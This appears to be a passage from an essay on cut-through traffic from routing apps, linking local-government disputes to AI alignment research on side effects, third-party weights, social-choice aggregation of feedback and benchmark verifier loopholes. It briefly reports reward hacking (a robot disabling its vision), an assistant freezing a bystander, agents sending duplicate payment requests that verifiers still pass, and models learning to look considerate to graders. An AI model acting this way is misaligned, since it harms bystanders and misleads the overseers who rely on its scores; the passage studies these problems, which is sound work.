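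But a larger government can count everyone's interests in principle and still overlook a small place. In 1996 the mayor of Stryków objected to a plan to end a section of motorway there. He warned that the traffic would pour through the town and suggested two other places to end it, one of them in another province. The provincial governor decided that he had no power to examine the objection, because his decision covered only the motorway within his own province. The section opened ten years later, and traffic poured through the town as the mayor had predicted. New Jersey's transportation commissioner did have the power to consider Leonia's street closures, but the legal test did not count quieter streets as a benefit.

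Local decisions can exclude outsiders just as easily. When residents of Whitley Heights, in Los Angeles, arranged to put gates across public streets, some people outside the area found out only after construction had begun. The California Court of Appeal's *Citizens Against Gated Enclaves v. Whitley Heights Civic Assn* (1994) records that many of them used the streets to commute or jog. They asked for a hearing, didn't get one, and sued.

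The smallest government that covers most of the people on both sides is probably best placed to settle the trade-off. That is the town for a street that serves only its own neighbourhood, but for a commuter shortcut it is more likely a county or a metropolitan authority, and the metropolitan authority may have to be created. A county is not always large enough or neutral enough. Before the California Court of Appeal decided *City of Lafayette v. County of Contra Costa* (1979), the city had sued its own county for the right to close a road to through traffic and lost at trial.

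Drivers would still be a majority in the regional body, so the state or nation should limit the harm any household has to bear, and courts should enforce that limit. The town should keep the right to propose a closure and to get a reasoned answer, because it will probably be the first to know which street has a problem. Similarly, the European Court of Human Rights says that national authorities are generally better placed than an international court to judge local needs, but it reviews whether their reasons are good enough.

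## Writing an objective that covers people who do not use the system

An authority that weighed everyone's interests fairly would still have to turn its judgment into something a program can maximize. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people want, have worked on much the same problem, mostly with simulated robots and chatbots.

### Serving the user and serving everyone else

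*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment that are often confused. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, whether or not other people bear costs. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting everyone it affects. One example in the paper is a social network whose recommendations increase political polarization. If this dismays the developer, direct alignment has failed because the system's goal was too narrow. If the developer finds out and keeps running the same software, the system is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

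Direct alignment takes three steps. The operator has to work out the goal and convey it to the system, and the system has to act on it. The app that sent drivers down Hall Lane did fairly well at all three. Its drivers wanted to save time, its builders set it to minimize travel time, and it found a faster road.

A navigation app that informs its users better can make things worse for everyone else. Pigou's highway and local street show this if each unit of traffic on the street does 0.5 of harm to residents. If a poor app tells only 30 percent of drivers about the street, the total cost, including the harm, is 0.94. If a perfect app tells everyone, they all take the street and the total rises to 1.5, even though no driver got bad advice.

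*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in simulated five-by-five grids. An AI assistant moves boxes to help one simulated person, the user, while a bystander tries to reach other squares. The study measured the bystander's empowerment, or how much the bystander's actions affect the state of the grid three steps later. In 27 to 96 percent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do and how it was trained, the bystander had less empowerment when the assistant helped the user than when it acted at random.

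The 96 percent figure came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. In the worst layouts, it froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Another assistant had the same powers but maximized the user's empowerment, and it did harm in only 27 percent of layouts. The researchers suspect that it planned around the bystander's movements and so didn't need to stop them. Neither assistant gave the bystander any weight, so the lower figure was mostly luck.

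Comparing the trained assistant with a random one is also a little odd. In some layouts the bystander started trapped behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there because the user had no reason to go to that corner. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it, so the measure counts the trained assistant's failure to help as a loss. It is reasonable to doubt whether an assistant owes a bystander that much help.

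Making a system less selfish doesn't help people whom its reward leaves out. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) provides a test suite for routing self-driving cars on 29 real road networks. Researchers can make a car selfish, altruistic or malicious by changing how its reward combines the travel times of the car, its group and all traffic. Even the altruistic setting covers only travel time, so it gives residents no more weight than the selfish one does.

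### Penalizing side effects

A designer cannot list everything a system must not harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. A penalty for breaking the vase would not protect the room's walls or electrical sockets. An objective that covers only part of the world in effect gives no weight to the rest, so the system may do a lot of damage for a tiny gain.

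One remedy they considered was a general penalty for changing the environment, which requires a baseline to measure change against. The starting state is a bad baseline because a robot would then resist changes that other people make. A routing app with a midnight baseline would count all rush-hour traffic as damage. A better baseline is what would have happened if the system had done nothing, although suddenly doing nothing can also cause harm, for example when a robot is carrying a heavy box. For a routing app, this baseline is the traffic a street would have had without the app, a figure missing from almost every dispute over cut-through traffic.

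Amodei and colleagues also considered using the same idea of empowerment to penalize a system's influence. But empowerment measures how precisely a system controls its surroundings, not how much it changes them. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes counts as a single bit, because it can only be on or off. A switch that moved traffic in ten cities at once would also count as one bit.

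Later methods penalized a system for putting states of the world out of its own reach, or for changing its own ability to pursue other goals. These penalties can protect a vase, since a robot can't repair a smashed one. They would do little for a residential street, because filling it with cars barely affects what a routing app can do next. Amodei and colleagues had already pointed out that side effects are only a proxy for externalities, since there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

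### Valuing what other people can still do

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put other people's prospects directly into the reward. In their basic version, the system earns its ordinary reward as it works. On its last step, it also earns an amount that depends on the state it leaves behind:

reward = *α*₁ × *r*₁ + *γ* × *α*₂ × Σ *P*(*V*) × *V*(*s′*)

Here *r*₁ is the system's own reward for that step and *s′* is the final state. Each *V* is one possible account of how well others could do from that state onward, *P*(*V*) is the probability that the account is right, and *γ* discounts the future. The researchers call *α*₁ and *α*₂ "caring coefficients". If *α*₂ is zero, the system ignores everyone else.

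Traffic has no last step, so it is better suited to a second version that adds a share of the other agents' rewards at every step. The researchers tested this version in a simulated workshop where two agents each had to make a box before leaving. Both needed the workshop's only key. The first agent learned its behavior, while the second followed a fixed routine.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
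|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent gives almost no weight to the second, it leaves with the key. Returning the key would lose the first agent one point and save the second agent 90, so any weight above 1/90 is enough to make the first agent return it. At a weight above 1, the first agent also lets the second go first, which changes who waits but not the total. Similarly, a one-minute detour that spares a school its morning traffic may help the school much more than it delays the driver, but an app that gives the school no weight will never select that route.

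Giving too much weight to people who do not use the system can also do damage. The same researchers retell an example of this in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024). An AI agent and a man called Bob both want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses Alice's garden. Each step loses one point, and Alice loses 20 if anyone walks on her flowers. With no weight on Alice, the agent walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes round. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to put up a fence, and Bob has to go round too. If Bob would have crossed the garden only once, the fence takes more than twice as many points as it saves Alice. Bob is in much the same position as the Englewood drivers who lost their route through Leonia.

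The formula also has to combine the interests of several people. In another of the 2021 examples, an agent plays with a doll and leaves it somewhere for the others. If the reward uses the others' average prospects, the agent leaves the doll close to most of them. If it uses the worst case, the agent leaves the doll where the longest walk anyone has to make is as short as possible. If it penalizes losses but gives no credit for gains, the agent doesn't move the doll at all, because moving it would leave one person worse off. That last rule would make it hard for a routing app to relieve any road by sending cars down another.

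The researchers also suggest rewarding the agent for leaving others able to start the tasks they may want to do. This suits a street well because it is easier to observe whether a resident can back out of the driveway at 7 a.m., or whether a child can cross to the bus stop, than how content they are.

Alamdari and colleagues admit that they have no method for finding out what other people value, and that different people's rewards may be on different scales. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They weighted the two people equally, but note that there is no ground truth about whom to favour. In 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user's reward fell.

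### A penalty or a limit

A weight on residents' losses is a penalty based on an estimate of harm, and that estimate may be wrong. With harm *h*, the program in the example of the highway and the local street minimizes (1 − *x*) + *x*² + *hx*. If the designer believes that *h* is 0.1, the program sends 45 percent of drivers down the street. A designer who distrusted the estimate could instead cap the street's share at 30 percent.

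| True harm | Total cost with the 0.1 penalty | Total cost with the 30% cap | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9775 | 0.94 | 0.9375 |
| 0 | 0.7525 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

If the true harm is 0.5, the cap's cost is 0.0025 above the lowest possible, and the penalty's is 0.04 above. If the traffic harms nobody, the cap's cost is 0.04 above the lowest possible, and the penalty's is 0.0025 above. The cap does better whenever the true harm is above 0.25. But a penalty of 0.4 would also have put 30 percent of the drivers on the street, and so would have done just as well as the cap. The cap does better in the first row because it was set more cautiously than the penalty.

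The economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows when the two instruments differ. In his basic model, uncertainty about the burden of avoiding the harm affects which one is better, but uncertainty about the harm itself does not. Here, that burden depends on how slow the highway is. When the highway slows, a fixed penalty lets more cars onto the street, but a cap does not.

Suppose the highway takes 48 minutes on half the mornings and 72 on the other half. If every car does the same harm and *h* is 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 gives the best result every morning, sending 15 percent of drivers down the street on the fast mornings and 35 percent on the slow ones. The best fixed cap, 25 percent, raises the average cost by 0.01. If each extra car instead does more harm than the last, so that total harm is 3*x*², the best fixed penalty leaves the cost 0.0225 above the lowest possible,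 compared with 0.0025 for the best fixed cap.

The kind of harm determines which case is closer to a real street. The first few cars add the most noise, so noise is a poor argument for a cap somewhere in the middle. Queues that block driveways or ambulances are a much better argument, because traffic does little harm of this kind until a queue forms and then does a great deal.

Korinek and Balwit similarly recommend taxes on activities that society wants less of, and bans on those too harmful to allow. They also point out that a society may agree option A is better than B and C without agreeing on how to rank B and C. A council could therefore set limits where nearly everyone agrees, such as banning diverted lorries from passing a primary school at opening time, and put the disputed weights to a vote.

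### Whose answers train the system

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback rather than writing a formula for what a chatbot should say. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a common view that a system accountable to many people should maximize their aggregate preferences. This view leaves open which people to include and how to combine their preferences.

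*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from the "stakeholder population", meaning everyone the system will affect. Developers can't ask all of them, so they could draw a representative sample, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives. But developers have mostly recruited raters through online work platforms. A rater who compares two answers about the quickest way home sees roughly what the driver would see, and has little reason to think of the people on the lane.

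Even with a perfect sample, someone still has to choose a voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be three plans for a street.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Leave it open | Add humps | Close it |
| 4 | Leave it open | Close it | Add humps |
| 9 | Add humps | Close it | Leave it open |
| 4 | Close it | Leave it open | Add humps |
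| 2 | Close it | Add humps | Leave it open |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Closing the street wins with 25 points, against 24 for humps and 20 for leaving the street open. Instant-runoff voting eliminates closure because it has the fewest first places, and leaving the street open then beats humps by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the plans two at a time. Each plan beats one of the others and loses to the other, so the method drops the narrowest majority, which is the 12 to 11 vote for leaving the street open over humps, and humps win.

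Standard training on human feedback makes this choice implicitly. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, this training ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score here is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The method favours answers that most people find acceptable, which might protect minorities, but it can protect only people whose preferences are in the data.

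Borda scores also depend on which alternatives are on the list. Suppose 60 people prefer an open street and 40 prefer a closed one, so the open street wins. Someone adds a second closure plan, identical except for the colour of the bollards, which everyone ranks just below the original. The open street now gets 120 points and the original closure plan gets 140, so the original closure plan wins although nobody's opinion has changed. Chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of copies can affect what the model learns.

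People may also exaggerate their ratings to change the result. If two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3, the average is 5. By claiming a 0, the third rater can pull it down to 4. The median stays at 6 either way, so using it removes the reason to exaggerate. However, the median would be a poor rule for deciding whether to route traffic through a neighborhood, because with 1,000 drivers and 60 households, the median opinion always belongs to a driver, no matter how much sleep the residents lose.

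Conitzer and colleagues propose that developers ask a jury to rank the possible answers and combine the rankings with a stated rule before training begins. This wouldn't settle which rule is fair, but people could see the rule and argue about it.

### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people are judged by it. AI researchers call the same problem reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and might switch off its own vision. Uber and Lyft did something similar when they locked drivers out of their apps to look more efficient under New York's pay formula.

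Measures meant to protect non-users are just as easy to game. If the threshold of 25,000 vehicles a day that Kuncheria and colleagues use for schools became a target, a company with 60,000 cars to send past three schools could send 20,000 past each and report that no school was exposed. Their simulation also shows that a partial measure can mislead even when no one cheats. In San Jose, the plan that minimized fuel use greatly reduced estimated highway accidents, mainly because it moved cars onto local roads. The researchers had no estimate yet for accidents on city streets, so a city that judged the plans by highway accidents would have picked the one that sent the most traffic past people's homes.

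Tests of AI agents have a similar gap. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) examined the programs that decide whether an agent has completed a task in two widely used benchmarks. One task is to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. When Abrich repeated the last request in a correct run, so that one coworker got it twice, the run still passed. In the other benchmark, the program checked once after the form was submitted, and it passed all 36 completed runs that filled in a field nobody had asked for. Neither program passed any run in which the requested work was missing or wrong.

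Like the resident, the coworker who gets two bills is affected by a task that someone else set. Developers also use such verdicts as training rewards, and three published training methods would have given the double request the full reward. An added check on the number of requests caught every duplicate and passed every correct run. Abrich designed the errors after reading the programs' code, so the results show that the gaps exist, but not how often agents make such errors. Because the duplicate doesn't change the score, an auditor has to look at the saved records to find it. For the same reason, a city should count the cars itself instead of relying on a company's summary.

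### What a public body should put in writing

*Sociotechnical Specification for the Broader Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles* (Gilbert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) argues that designers of self-driving cars should specify the cars' effects on the whole transport system, as well as the safety and efficiency of each vehicle. A related paper, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), proposes a document to go with any system that keeps learning after its release. The report states what the system optimizes and why, whom it affects, how they can seek redress, and what would prompt a change. The report is updated over time and includes a log of revisions. One of the paper's sample reports is for a traffic-control system.

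A city that buys a routing or signal service could ask for much the same thing in its contract. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Item | Hard to enforce | Easier to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Affected groups | All road users | Drivers, people waiting to cross, residents of every street that gains traffic, the next town |
| Measures for non-users | Number of complaints | Hourly traffic and night-time noise on those streets; seconds waited at crossings |
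| Limits | Make an effort to avoid side streets | At most 60 through trips an hour on a listed street, counting all services together |
| Tests | Average speed before and after | The system on and off on random days, with the city counting on the streets that gain traffic |
| Complaints | A form inside the app | A phone number and a form that need no account, with a written answer within 14 days |
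| Revision | When necessary | A fixed date, or sooner if traffic breaks a limit twice in a month |

The weak version of the limit is close to the duty in France's decree. The city should also report each group's results separately, because an average can hide harm to one group. In San Francisco, schools where at least three-quarters of the pupils belong to ethnic minorities make up 24 percent of all schools but 47 percent of those exposed to heavy traffic, according to Kuncheria and colleagues.

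The test has to run long enough to detect a change. Say a street carries 300 cars a day, and the number typically varies by 60 from one day to the next. By the usual statistical formula, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect needs about

days in each condition = 16 × (daily variation ÷ effect)²

If the app adds 60 cars a day, 16 weekdays with it and 16 without are enough, or between six and seven weeks. If it adds 30, the test needs 64 of each, or about six months. If a company ran a two-week trial and found no significant effect on the street, that would be weak evidence that the app had none. Alternating days also misses slow changes in drivers' habits, so the city should keep counting cars after the trial.

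A separate route for complaints matters because tests measure only what somebody thought of beforehand. The homeowner in Southfield says that apps send drivers across his lawn, which no traffic counter would record. A date for revision matters because the right numbers change. A limit that suits a street today may be too loose once a school opens there, and without a set date the residents would have to fight to have it reconsidered.

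Who writes the document also matters. Bellenguez and colleagues argue that a designer can't carry all the responsibility, partly because designers make their choices before anyone uses the system and without the affected people present. They want professionals to explain the choices and their limits publicly, so that responsibility is shared. An engineer can say how a 60-car limit would affect journey times, but the council should choose the limit.

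### What AI developers tell their models about third parties

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should act on (Anthropic itself, businesses that build on the model, and users). Anthropic also asks Claude to care about other people's interests. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing it. The constitution's standards for professional conduct include not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf.

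The constitution uses both penalties and limits. Claude has to weigh most harms case by case, considering factors such as how likely and severe they are and whether the person affected consented. A few hard constraints, such as never helping to make biological weapons, apply whatever the benefit.

The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions in a chain of command that runs from the company to developers to users. They tell models that act in the world to prefer approaches with fewer unexpected side effects, especially ones that are hard to reverse, and to tell the user about them. This guidance mainly addresses effects that the developer or user would not endorse. By that standard, sending 600 cars down a country lane would be acceptable, because the drivers were happy with the route. Other rules, such as those on privacy and illegal acts, protect outsiders whatever the user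 thinks.

Neither document specifies how much a stranger's loss should count against a user's gain. A numerical weight would be absurd for most conversations, but without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model gives third parties the weight its developer intended.

Written rules can't prevent every mistake, either. Abrich notes that an agent may repeat an action because it can't tell whether the first attempt worked. In 29 failed runs from one benchmark's own trials, the agent made the same payment request twice. A rule against harming third parties doesn't help if the agent doesn't know it has already sent the request.

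Training agents to notice such risks is still difficult. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compared ways of training agents on examples of their mistakes. When a request could have referred to more than one contact, none of the trained versions learned to ask which one the user meant. An agent that guesses wrong may send one person a message meant for another.

### Where AI agents differ from routing apps

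A routing app only gives advice. The driver decides whether to turn into the lane, sees the children playing there, and can be fined for speeding past them. An AI agent that fills in a form or sends a payment request acts by itself, often with nobody watching, so any harm may go unnoticed. The case for limits on agents is therefore stronger than the traffic examples suggest.

Towns also have defences that most people lack online. A bollard stops a car whatever the app recommends, and banning a turn removes it from the app's map. A request that automated programs stay off a website is more like Leonia's signs, which worked only on drivers who chose to obey them.

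The people a chatbot affects outside the conversation are also harder to find. A diverted car passes particular houses, so a town can count the cars and talk to the residents. A chatbot's effects may be spread over thousands of places, and many of the people affected will never learn that an AI system was involved. A test that alternates days works when the harm appears on the same street on the same day, but it would be poor at detecting a gradual change in what people believe.

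Adding a term to the objective is also much simpler for a routing app than for a language model. If a town could persuade Google to treat a street as four minutes slower than it is, the app's routes would change immediately and in ways that are easy to predict. A language model has no such number to change. Its developer can reward considerate behaviour in training, but the model may learn something slightly different, such as how to look considerate to whoever is grading it.

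Finally, some losses to third parties should not count against an action. An AI system that helps someone write a better job application makes the other applicants worse off, and one that helps a reporter expose a fraud harms the fraudster. Korinek and Balwit similarly note that society allows a firm to improve its product even if this badly hurts its rivals, as long as the firm obeys the law and consumers benefit. Deciding which losses count is therefore a much larger part of writing an objective for an AI assistant than for a routing app, where nearly all the losses are noise, fumes, danger and delay.
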